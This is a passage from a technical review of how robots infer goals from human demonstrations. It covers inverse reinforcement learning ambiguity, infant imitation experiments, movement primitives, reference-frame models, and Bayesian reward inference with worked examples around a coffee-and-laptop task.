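$R$ lists the reward in each state, and $\pi$ is the observed policy. $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ gives them for action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R$ is the expected total reward from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy would increase the expected total reward.

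A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since all actions are then equally good. To choose among the reward functions that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell suggest picking one under which that policy outperforms worse ones by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour itself doesn't justify it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Varied environments can remove much of the rest, as a varied demonstration did in the coffee example. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a robot can recover the reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes that the person's choices follow a known pattern, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur.

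Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without an assumption of that kind. Their argument begins with four steps:

1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn their wants into actions. A reward function $R$ represents the wants. A planner $p$, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, represents everything else, including mistakes and biases.
2. The robot observes neither of these. At best it learns the policy $\pi$ that they produce together, so that $p(R) = \pi$.
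3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.
4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, however much of it the robot observes.

In the coffee task, the user may want to keep coffee away from the laptop and be good at it, or want to soak the laptop and be very bad at it. Both explanations predict the same three passes, but a skilful robot that accepted the second would pour coffee over the keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result showing that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

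The obvious response is that the second explanation is ridiculous, and that a robot should prefer simple explanations. Bensch and Hellström themselves suggest Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, as one way to reduce ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann take this suggestion seriously and measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. The argument then continues:

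5. Any pair that produces $\pi$ contains enough information to reconstruct $\pi$, so its description cannot be much shorter than that of $\pi$ itself.
6. Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, they want at each moment to perform exactly the action they are performing.
7. A sensible pair has to describe the person's particular biases and errors, which makes it longer.
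8. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore cannot tell a reward function from its exact opposite.

Some steps are better supported than others. Armstrong and Mindermann present step 7 as a conjecture, supported by examples of how complicated human biases are. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so they restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. Step 8 seems the hardest to reject, because it requires only a language in which adding a minus sign makes a program slightly longer.

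A few demonstrations never reveal a user's complete policy, so a robot cannot avoid having to infer the user's intention by simply copying the policy and ignoring the reasons for it.

### How much shared assumptions can settle

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will be enough.

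This hope seems reasonable for household tasks. Most adults can move a mug roughly where they want it, so a robot that assumes moderate competence will seldom go badly wrong, and it can rule out the laptop-soaking explanation. The assumption is less safe when users err in the same direction every time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this misleads software designed to handle only random errors. It would probably infer, for example, that the non-experts who struggled to demonstrate a quick pick-up preferred to go slowly.

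If people share assumptions of this kind, the assumptions may appear early in life, and psychologists have looked for them in infants. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar toys. Ten of the children watched an adult try and fail to do something with each toy. With one toy, the adult tried three times to push a button with a stick, but hit the box to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. The adult did not comment or look disappointed. A child who went only by what happened could have concluded that the task was to tap the box in three places.

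Children who had seen the adult try and fail to perform an act tended to complete it themselves, about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. In a second experiment, children watched either an adult trying to pull a toy apart or a mechanical device making the same movements as the adult's hands. Those who watched the device were less likely to pull the toy apart afterwards. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not machines, as having goals.

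Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected a simpler explanation, that infants can work out what to do from the toys themselves. They repeated the experiment with forty 19-month-olds and added a group that saw each toy only before and after the act, while a screen hid the adult's actions.

| What the infants saw | Target acts within 20 seconds | Target act as the first action |
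|---|---|---|
| The complete act | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| Only the start and the end | 48% | 26% |
| Unrelated handling of the toy | 25% | 12% |

Infants who had seen no attempt did nearly as well as those who had seen failed attempts. Each group had only ten infants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the results make it doubtful that infants in these experiments were inferring what the adult intended. They may just have worked out that a loop fits over a hook. Knowing what objects are for would help a robot in much the same way, because this knowledge also narrows down the possible tasks and also comes from outside the demonstration.

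Another experiment bears more directly on the problem of incidental acts. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants the adult's hands were free, and for others she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group used their own foreheads, compared with 21% in the other group. The researchers proposed that infants consider why someone acts in an odd way. They would copy the adult when her hands were free because she must have had a reason to use her head, but when her hands were busy they would see it as a workaround, like moving the cracker box to make room for the bowl.

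Later experiments have cast doubt on this explanation. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were not. They then let a new group get used to seeing the adult wrapped in the blanket before the demonstration. Her hands were just as busy, so the original explanation predicts little copying, but 73% of these infants used their heads. Beisert and colleagues conclude that infants in the earlier experiment copied less because the blanket distracted them. They also tried to distract infants with red smiley faces while the adult's hands were free. Copying fell to 53%, but with about 15 infants in each group, the drop was not statistically significant.

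Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the original pattern. In two studies with 63 children, 50% and 42% copied the head touch, and hiding the adult's hands made no significant difference. Unlike in the 2002 study, however, the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were covered. Heimann and colleagues also describe a third explanation, that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, but an adult holding a blanket does not.

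The head-touch experiments are therefore weak evidence that infants reason about why people do things, but there is other evidence. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) argue in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can make such inferences about reaching before they have experience of reaching for things themselves.

Even if adults and infants share a rich set of assumptions, these will be most useful for inferring wants that nearly everyone has, such as keeping coffee out of a laptop. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a designer's assumptions may not suit every user. General assumptions also help little with household rules like the one about the red-handled knife. If an owner always washes the knife by hand, a robot can't tell from such assumptions whether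 the owner objects to the dishwasher or just happened to be standing at the sink.

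## Carrying a shown movement over to new positions

A robot can adapt a movement to new positions without knowing what people generally want if its designer assumes that some feature of the movement stays the same when objects move. Methods that make this assumption can work from one to about ten demonstrations, and they differ in which feature they hold constant. Dynamic movement primitives keep the shape of the path between its start and its goal, while probabilistic movement primitives stay within the range of paths that the user showed. Task-parameterized mixture models keep the movement's position relative to the objects it followed most consistently.

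### A spring and a learned push

A dynamic movement primitive moves the gripper as if a damped spring connected it to the goal. The spring alone would produce a plain, direct movement, so the software adds a learned push that bends the path into the demonstrated shape. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, give these equations for one direction of movement:

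$$\tau \dot z = \alpha_z\big(\beta_z(g-y)-z\big)+f(x), \qquad \tau\dot y = z, \qquad \tau\dot x=-\alpha_x x$$

Here $y$ is the gripper's position, $g$ is the goal, $z$ is the velocity multiplied by $\tau$, and $\tau$ sets how long the movement lasts. The constants $\alpha_z$ and $\beta_z$ set the stiffness and damping of the spring. If $\beta_z = \alpha_z/4$, the spring alone brings the gripper to the goal without overshooting. The variable $x$ acts as a clock that starts at 1 and decays towards 0 at a rate set by $\alpha_x$. The push, or forcing term, is:

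$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i \psi_i(x)\,w_i}{\sum_i\psi_i(x)}\;x\,(g-y_0)$$

Each $\psi_i$ is a bump centred on one part of the movement, and its weight $w_i$ sets how hard to push there. The starting position is $y_0$. Multiplying by $x$ makes the push fade, so the gripper ends at the goal whatever the weights are.

One demonstration is enough to find the weights. As Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, explain, the software rearranges the equations to calculate the push that would have produced the recorded movement at each moment:

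$$f_{\text{target}} = \tau^2\ddot y-\alpha_z\big(\beta_z(g-y)-\tau\dot y\big)$$

It then fits each weight to these values by a weighted regression, which has an exact solution.

The factor $g-y_0$ stretches the movement to suit a new goal. If the coaster is 80 cm to the right of the mug during teaching and someone later moves it to 100 cm, the path becomes 25% longer from left to right and otherwise looks the same.

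This works badly in a direction where the start and the goal nearly coincide. Suppose the coaster is 2 cm further from the user than the mug, but the path bulges 30 cm towards the user to get round the laptop. If someone moves the coaster another 2 cm back, $g-y_0$ doubles and the bulge grows to 60 cm. If they put it 2 cm nearer the user than the mug, $g-y_0$ changes sign and the mug swings round the far side of the laptop. If the coaster is exactly level with the mug, the push in that direction disappears and the robot carries the mug straight over the laptop.

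Gutierrez and colleagues describe a 2008 version that removes the factor from the forcing term. Moving the goal 2 cm then moves the end of the path 2 cm and leaves the bulge at about 30 cm. But the equations still don't represent the laptop. Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald point out in *TReF-6* (2025) that a dynamic movement primitive doesn't account for its surroundings unless an engineer adds further forces. Someone also has to decide what the goal is attached to. In *Teaching the Teacher*, by Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, the user can name an object; otherwise, the goal stays where the demonstration ended.

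### A range of paths

Probabilistic movement primitives, which Paraschos and colleagues introduced in 2013, use several demonstrations and record how they differ. The software describes each path by a list of weights $w$, so that the position at time $t$ is $\phi_t^\top w$ plus some noise, where $\phi_t$ lists the heights of the bumps at that time. It then fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the weights from all the demonstrations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the path has to pass through a new point $y^*$ at time $t$, the software conditions the Gaussian on that point:

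$$\mu' = \mu + k\,(y^*-\phi_t^\top\mu), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - k\,\phi_t^\top\Sigma, \qquad k=\frac{\Sigma\,\phi_t}{\phi_t^\top\Sigma\,\phi_t+\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how far the path may miss the point. For example, a path might have two weights, its distances from the table's near edge early on and later on. The averages are 10 and 20 cm, each weight has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3, so paths that start further out tend to stay further out. If the path must be at exactly 12 cm early on, the early average rises by 2 cm and the later one by $2 \times 3/4 = 1.5$ cm, to 21.5 cm. The variance of the later distance falls from 4 to 1.75 because the early position gives some information about the later one.

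The covariances let the robot adjust a whole path to fit one new point, but they are hard to estimate. Ten weights for each of seven joints make 70 weights, with 2,485 different variances and covariances. Three demonstrations leave nearly all of these undetermined, so every new path is the average path plus a mixture of the differences between the three. Von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning*, say the method usually needs around 50 demonstrations, although some variants need fewer. They add that adjusting paths this way mostly limits the robot to situations between those it was shown.

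Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues are more optimistic about this method. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), they plan a study in a real home and choose the method partly because it can learn from limited demonstrations. They also expect it to cope better with moved objects than a policy that only copies actions. The study has no results yet.

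### One model per reference frame

A more direct way to handle moved objects is to describe the same movement from several places at once. In *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*, Calinon (2015) first tested an obvious alternative, using four demonstrations to train a standard statistical method to predict the movement from an object's position and direction. The method did well between the demonstrated positions, but far outside them its predictions tended to collapse towards an average of the demonstrated movements.

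A task-parameterized mixture model instead proceeds as follows:

1. The designer lists candidate reference frames, such as the mug's starting place, the coaster, the laptop and the robot's base.
2. The software rewrites every demonstration as seen from each frame. In the coaster's frame, for example, each position becomes a distance and direction from the coaster.
3. It divides the movement into stages and fits a Gaussian to each stage in each frame. The mean is where the gripper usually was relative to that frame, and the variance is how much this differed between demonstrations.
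4. In a new scene, it moves each frame's Gaussians to wherever the corresponding object now is.
5. It combines the frames' predictions for each stage, giving more weight to those with less variance, and joins the results into a smooth path.

Zhu, Gienger and Kober (2022), in *Learning Task-Parameterized Skills from Few Demonstrations*, write the combination for each stage as:

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1}=\sum_n\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}, \qquad \hat\mu=\hat\Sigma\sum_n\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\hat\mu_n$$

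Here $\hat\mu_n$ and $\hat\Sigma_n$ are the mean and covariance from frame $n$ after step 4. The result is an average weighted by precision, which is the inverse of variance.

Suppose the robot is about to set the mug down. The coaster's frame predicts a position 10 cm along the table with a variance of 1, and the frame at the mug's starting place predicts 20 cm with a variance of 9. The precisions are 1 and 1/9, so the combined position is:

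$$\frac{1\times 10+\tfrac19\times 20}{1+\tfrac19}=11\text{ cm}$$

The combined variance is 0.9. Calinon derives the same answer by minimizing the sum of the squared distances to the predictions, each divided by that prediction's variance. This sum is $1/1 + 81/9 = 10$ at 11 cm, compared with about 11.1 at 10 cm and 27.8 at 15 cm.

The weights can change during the movement. When the gripper closes on the mug, its position relative to the mug hardly varies, so the mug's frame has the most weight. By the end, the coaster's frame has the most. *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation* (2019) explains that moving the Gaussians with their objects before combining them lets the robot extrapolate to new situations.

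### When low variation misleads

These methods all assume that whatever varied little across the demonstrations is important. Task-parameterized models use this assumption to weight the frames, and probabilistic movement primitives use it to keep new paths close to the demonstrated ones wherever those were similar. A dynamic movement primitive is the extreme case, since a single demonstration has no variation and the robot preserves the whole shape of that movement. *VIDP* (2026) also converts the variances into stiffness, so that the arm can yield more at some stages of a task than at others.

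The assumption is often sensible. A person who carries a mug to a coaster several times will take slightly different routes but end at the coaster every time. However, low variation can also come from habit, chance or too few demonstrations.

A fruit bowl might happen to stand 15 cm behind the coaster in every demonstration. The mug's final position is then as consistent relative to the bowl as relative to the coaster, so both frames have the same variance, say 1. If someone later moves the coaster 30 cm to the right and leaves the bowl, the two frames' predictions are 30 cm apart and have equal weight, so the robot sets the mug down halfway between them, on the bare table 15 cm from the coaster. The error comes from a spurious correlation, a link between an irrelevant detail and the right action that holds in the demonstrations but not in general.

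Repeating the demonstration with nothing moved would again not help, but moving the coaster once would. Suppose the mug ends at 0, 0, 0 and then 30 cm relative to the bowl. The bowl's frame now has a mean of 7.5 cm and a variance of 225 cm². If the coaster moves 20 cm, the robot goes to 19.9 cm.

A similar problem arises if the mug starts in the same place in every demonstration, even if the user moves the coaster. The gripper's position when it closes is then equally consistent relative to the mug and relative to the robot's base, so the robot gives both equal weight. If the mug later stands 20 cm to one side, the gripper closes 10 cm away from it. The user therefore has to vary the position of every object that might move.

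Even when positions vary, a few demonstrations may agree by luck. The frame at the mug's starting place has a variance of 9. If positions follow a bell curve, the chance that three independent demonstrations show a variance of 1 or less in that frame is about 11%. In the earlier example, this would send the robot to 15 cm instead of 11. The chance falls to about 2% with five demonstrations and below 0.1% with ten, but each additional irrelevant frame makes an accidental agreement more likely.

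Zhu, Gienger and Kober try to make up for sparse data with synthetic demonstrations. Their software fits a model to the real demonstrations, uses it to generate a movement in a randomly chosen new arrangement, and retrains the model with that movement added. It keeps the movement only if the new model reproduces the real demonstrations better. In a simulated task with three real demonstrations, this cut the error on three unseen ones by 12%. Adding noise to copies of the three real demonstrations instead improved the fit to those three but increased the error on the unseen ones by 18%.

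Synthetic data of this kind could not correct the mistake about the fruit bowl. The model that generates the new movements already gives the bowl half the weight, and the bowl is in its usual place in every real demonstration used to check those movements.

With a single demonstration, the variance is zero in every frame. The software can't divide by zero, so it has to add something to each variance. If it adds the same small amount to all of them, every frame gets equal weight, and the robot aims for the average of the frames' predictions, which may not be a useful position.

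A better method would distinguish variability from certainty, as von Hartz and colleagues do when comparing models. Variability is how much people's movements differ at a given stage, and certainty is how much evidence the robot has about that stage. A single demonstration shows no variability but provides very little evidence, so a method that treats zero variance as a strict requirement mistakes a lack of variability for certainty.

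An obstacle that appears in only one demonstration has the opposite effect and makes something important look unimportant. Suppose the user carries the mug 10 cm above the table in four demonstrations, then lifts it to 40 cm in the fifth to clear a 30 cm vase. The average height is 16 cm and the variance is 180 cm². A robot that follows the average will hit the vase when it is there and lift the mug higher than necessary when it is not. The high variance also suggests that height hardly matters.

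Giving the vase its own reference frame does not necessarily solve this. Zhu, Gienger and Kober note that people do not always pass an obstacle from a similar direction, which makes the demonstrations ambiguous. If the user passes on a different side each time, the average path again goes through the obstacle. According to *VIDP*, task-parameterized mixture models also have trouble separating movements that are close together but go in opposite directions.

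Von Hartz and colleagues deal with this by sorting the demonstrations into groups of similar movements and fitting a model to each group. In four simulated tasks with several valid solutions, such as hanging a cup on any of three pegs, their robot succeeded in 94% of attempts after 15 demonstrations. A diffusion policy, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise, succeeded in 46% after 100 demonstrations.

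The robot normally picks a group with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations in it, but it can rule out groups that would lead to a collision. If a vase appeared in only one demonstration, its group would still contain only that demonstration, and the robot could not estimate the group's variability. Collision checking also would not teach the robot to keep 20 cm from a laptop, because a mug 5 cm above the keyboard does not collide with anything.

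The three passes in the coffee task show another way an important condition can vary a lot. The closest distances to the laptop had a variance of 1, while those to the person had a variance of about 156. If the software treats these distances as positions along a line, the laptop's frame gets about 156 times the weight of the person's. If the person then moved 30 cm closer to the path, their frame would shift the mug by only about 2 mm.

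Yet the user cares about both, and a distance can vary widely while staying above a minimum. A Gaussian has a mean and a spread but no minimum, so more demonstrations would improve the estimates of the mean and spread without revealing that the user wants a minimum distance.

### Selecting frames automatically

Designers used to supply the relevant frames themselves. In *The Art of Imitation* (von Hartz, Welschehold and colleagues, 2024), a system called TAPAS-GMM selects them from camera images and five demonstrations. It first divides each demonstration into skills at the points where the arm pauses. A pretrained vision network then finds matching points on the objects in different images, and each point becomes a candidate frame. For each skill, the software fits a separate model in every candidate frame and gives frame $f$ a score:

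$$\omega(f)=\max_k\frac{\det(\Sigma_k^f)^{-1}}{\sum_c\det(\Sigma_k^c)^{-1}}$$

Here $k$ indexes the stages of the skill, $c$ indexes the candidate frames, and the determinant $\det$ measures the overall spread. The score is therefore the frame's largest share of the total precision at any stage. The software keeps the frames that score above a threshold. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would discard the frame at the mug's starting place and go to 10 cm instead of 11.

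Von Hartz, Welschehold and colleagues tested this selection by leaving it out and, separately, by making it once for the whole task instead of once per skill. They measured each success rate over 200 simulated attempts.

| Task | All frames kept | Frames chosen once per task | Frames chosen per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup on a peg | 3% | 10% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 62% | 62% | 90% |
| Slide a block to a target | 66% | 66% | 95% |

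The frame at the gripper's starting position lowered the success rate in all of the tasks. It is useful while the arm approaches an object but becomes irrelevant once the gripper is lined up.

On a real robot arm, the full system succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts on seven tasks, including making coffee, while a standard task-parameterized mixture model succeeded in 0% to 68%. This comparison overstates the benefit of frame selection, because the standard model also lacked the division into skills.

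MiDiGaP, the grouping method that von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues published in 2025, reuses this frame selection but replaces the few broad Gaussians per skill with one for every twentieth of a second. After five demonstrations per task, it averaged 98% on five simulated tasks that mostly need straight movements, compared with 93% for TAPAS-GMM. On five tasks where the exact path or speed matters, such as opening a microwave and wiping a desk, it averaged 95%, compared with 19% for TAPAS-GMM. Choosing the right frames is therefore not enough if the model smooths away the details of the movement within them.

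These results are impressive for five demonstrations, but the object positions in the simulated tasks varied at random, and that variation is what separates relevant frames from irrelevant ones. A lay user may not move anything between demonstrations. The score also relies on low variation, so it would not rule out the fruit bowl. The bowl and the coaster would each have half the precision, and the software would keep both.

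### Finding a frame from one movement

With only one demonstration, the robot needs a different kind of assumption. *RE4* (2026) specifies the frame of reference in advance. Its software finds the moment in the demonstrations most similar to the current situation and replays the actions relative to the object the robot is manipulating. This seems well suited to grasping a mug by its handle wherever the mug stands, since the handle determines where the fingers must go.

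TReF-6, the system that Ding and colleagues developed, infers the frame from the shape of the path. The idea is that a single point in the scene often governs a movement, as a hinge does when someone opens a door. For each candidate point $p$, the software compares the direction from the gripper to $p$ with the gripper's acceleration:

$$S(p)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\frac{p-x_t}{\|p-x_t\|+\epsilon}-\ddot x_t\right\|$$

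Here $x_t$ is the gripper's position at moment $t$, $\ddot x_t$ is its acceleration, $T$ is the number of moments, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The software searches for the point with the highest score, starting near the places where the gripper accelerated most. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then identifies the visible feature that best matches this point. The software finds the same feature in a new scene, places the reference frame there, and runs a dynamic movement primitive in it.

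In simulation, this search located the hidden point more accurately than four alternatives at every noise level from 10% to 80%, though a simpler method based on intersecting lines did slightly better without noise. However, the researchers generated the simulated movements by pulling an object towards a fixed point, so the test does not show how often human demonstrations follow that pattern.

The tests on a real arm are better evidence. After one demonstration per task, the robot opened cabinet doors in new positions and orientations in 66.7% of attempts. It also wiped a whiteboard at new angles in 66.7% of attempts, and in 85.7% of the attempts where it had first grasped the brush. An ordinary dynamic movement primitive could not adapt to the new hinges or surface angles, even though the researchers gave it the door handle's position.

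Many of the failures came from perception. The system mistook red or blue rods for a purple one and struggled to judge depth when a door was nearly edge-on to the camera. Ding and colleagues found that one reference frame was enough for the simple tasks they tested. It would not be enough for the coffee task, where the mug has to reach the coaster and stay clear of the laptop, because the coaster and laptop may move independently.

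## Inferring what the user was trying to achieve

Methods that preserve a movement's shape or its position relative to an object cannot represent a purpose such as keeping coffee away from a laptop, because routes of many different shapes would achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the purpose instead. The robot assumes that the user moved as they did because the movement scored well on some reward function, and works out which reward functions would make that movement likely.

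A robot that learns this way can perform better than the person who taught it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who have to steer an arm with a joystick that moves it in only one plane at a time. The software uses their demonstrations to infer a reward for progress through the task. This reward depends on the states the arm reaches, not on the user's actions. A real arm trained on it finished its task in 12 seconds, ten times faster than one trained by behavioral cloning, which copies the user's actions.

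### From scores to probabilities

Lay users do not move perfectly, so the robot needs a model of how people choose movements that allows for error. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which people are more likely to take routes that score higher:

$$P(\xi\mid w,\beta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\Phi(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\Phi(\xi')\big)}, \qquad \Phi(\xi)=\sum_t\phi(s^t)$$

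As before, $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi$ lists the feature values at each moment, and $w$ lists the weights. $\Phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the feature values over the trajectory, so $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$ is the total reward. The sum in the denominator covers every trajectory the user could have taken. At $\beta=0$ users choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the trajectory with the highest reward.

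In the first example with the mug, the level route round the laptop scored 6.95, the level route over it 6.60, and the tilted route round it 5.95. If these are the only routes and $\beta=1$, the model gives them probabilities of 48%, 34% and 18%. With $\beta=5$, the probabilities are 85%, 15% and 0.6%.

A real arm can take infinitely many routes, so the software has to approximate the sum over them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used a sample of 1,500 routes, each planned to score well under a random set of weights.

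### Updating a belief about the user

The robot can now reason backwards from routes to weights with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability it gives to the demonstrations:

$$P(w\mid\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\xi_i\mid w)$$

Suppose two routes to the coaster are equally short, but one passes close to the laptop. A user who cares about the laptop takes the route farther from it 90% of the time and the closer one by mistake 10% of the time. A user who doesn't care takes each route half the time. Before the demonstrations, the robot assigns equal probability to both kinds of user.

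| Routes the user took | Probability if the user cares | Probability if indifferent | Belief that the user cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Far, far | 0.81 | 0.25 | 76% |
| Far, far, far | 0.729 | 0.125 | 85% |
| Far, far, near | 0.081 | 0.125 | 39% |

The last column is the second divided by the sum of the second and third. Each far pass multiplies the odds that the user cares by 1.8, while each near pass divides them by 5. After two far passes and one near pass, the odds are therefore lower than they were at the start.

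This result depends heavily on the 90%, which is an assumption about how careful people are. Halving $\beta$ would reduce it to 75%, and the same two far passes and one near pass would then raise the belief slightly, to 53%. If the robot expected 99%, the same passes would lower the belief to 7%, so a robot that expects too much precision from a lay user will mistake slips for indifference.

The effort a route takes also matters. If the far route were so much longer that an indifferent user would take it only 10% of the time, but a user who cares would still take it 90% of the time, seeing the user take it once would raise the robot's belief that the user cares to 90%.

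The robot can act before it is certain. One option Bobu and colleagues describe is to choose the movement with the best average score across all the reward functions the robot still considers possible. At 39%, such a robot would still take the far route, because that route is no longer than the other and the laptop might matter. Other systems keep only the best-fitting reward function. For example, Hwang and colleagues train a neural network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which gives no measure of uncertainty about the result.

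### Indifference or inattention

The model so far uses one $\beta$ for everything, as if users took equal care over every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own:

$$P(\xi\mid w,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is how much feature $i$ matters to the user, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully the user attended to it while demonstrating. Only their product appears in the formula, so a weight of 2 with attention of 0.1 gives every route the same probability as a weight of 0.2 with attention of 1. If attention is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight.

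With a single $\beta$ the problem is mild. Doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the relative weights also stay the same, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights. This doesn't work when attention differs between features, because the relative weights are then unknown too.

In the coffee task, the mug's distance from the person varied a lot because the user was mostly watching the laptop. Merker and colleagues point out that existing methods treat such inconsistency as evidence that the user gives a feature little weight. A robot using such a method would probably conclude that distance from the person hardly matters, and might later carry hot coffee right past them.

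More data would not help. Suppose the robot considers a third kind of user, who cares about the laptop but isn't paying attention, and so takes the far route 50% of the time. The robot starts with probabilities of 50% for indifference, 25% for attentive caring and 25% for inattentive caring. If the user then takes each route 50 times, the robot can rule out attentive caring, but it is left with 67% for indifference and 33% for inattentive caring, the same two-to-one ratio it started with.

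When several goals fit the demonstrations equally well, the robot needs other information to choose between them. It could assume that nearly everyone cares about hot coffee near people, or it could ask a question, which is Merker and colleagues' approach.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

A robot can also misread what the user wants because its list of features omits something the user cares about. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not reveal this omission, because it only compares the available explanations and ranks one highest even when all of them are poor.

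Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer $\beta$ along with the weights. The most probable $\beta$ is high if some set of weights explains the demonstration well, and low if none does, because the user then appears to be acting at random. For instance, a robot might know only about the laptop and consider two possible preferences, one for the far route and one for the near route. The user follows the preference 90% of the time if $\beta$ is high and 50% of the time if $\beta$ is zero. If all four combinations of preference and $\beta$ start out equally likely and the user takes each route twice, the probability that $\beta$ is zero rises from 50% to 89%.

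In one test, 12 people moved a robot arm by hand, carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop in the way. The robot had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

- When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop and lowered the confidence when the researchers combined all 12.
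- When people tried to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot had low confidence in every set of weights.
- When people had the same aim but started from a different position, some of their routes also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the user wanted to avoid the laptop. Combining all the demonstrations reduced its confidence, because other people had ignored the laptop.
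- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. One such demonstration was hard to interpret, but all 12 together pointed to the correct weights.

The third result is the most worrying, since a household robot may have only one user and a few demonstrations. A longer list of features would be less likely to omit the right one, but Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong explanation could then fit more easily. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a user who doesn't care about any of the features on the robot's list would produce it.

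Still, a robot that can detect when it does not understand can stop and ask, or keep its earlier beliefs. In another experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up behaving closer to the target than one that took every correction at face value. When the robot had the feature, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated its confidence, although they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task.

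### Users who are trying to teach

The noisily rational model describes someone doing a task, but a user who guides a robot's arm is usually trying to teach it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, propose that people who are showing a task choose a route according to what an observer would infer from it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi\mid w)\propto P_{\text{observe}}(w\mid\xi)^{\alpha}$$

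The right-hand side is the observer's belief in the correct weights after seeing the route, computed with the Bayesian update above. A larger $\alpha$ means the teacher more reliably picks the most informative route.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told some of them to reach a given goal and others to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one direction of approach made the destination clearer. People who were showing a partner the goal used that approach in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it.

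The second experiment, with another 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. People asked to show the task went out of their way to step on different safe colours, and some went back and forth over them. On average, the people showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those simply doing it. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, it inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing routes, even though it was designed for people who are simply doing a task.

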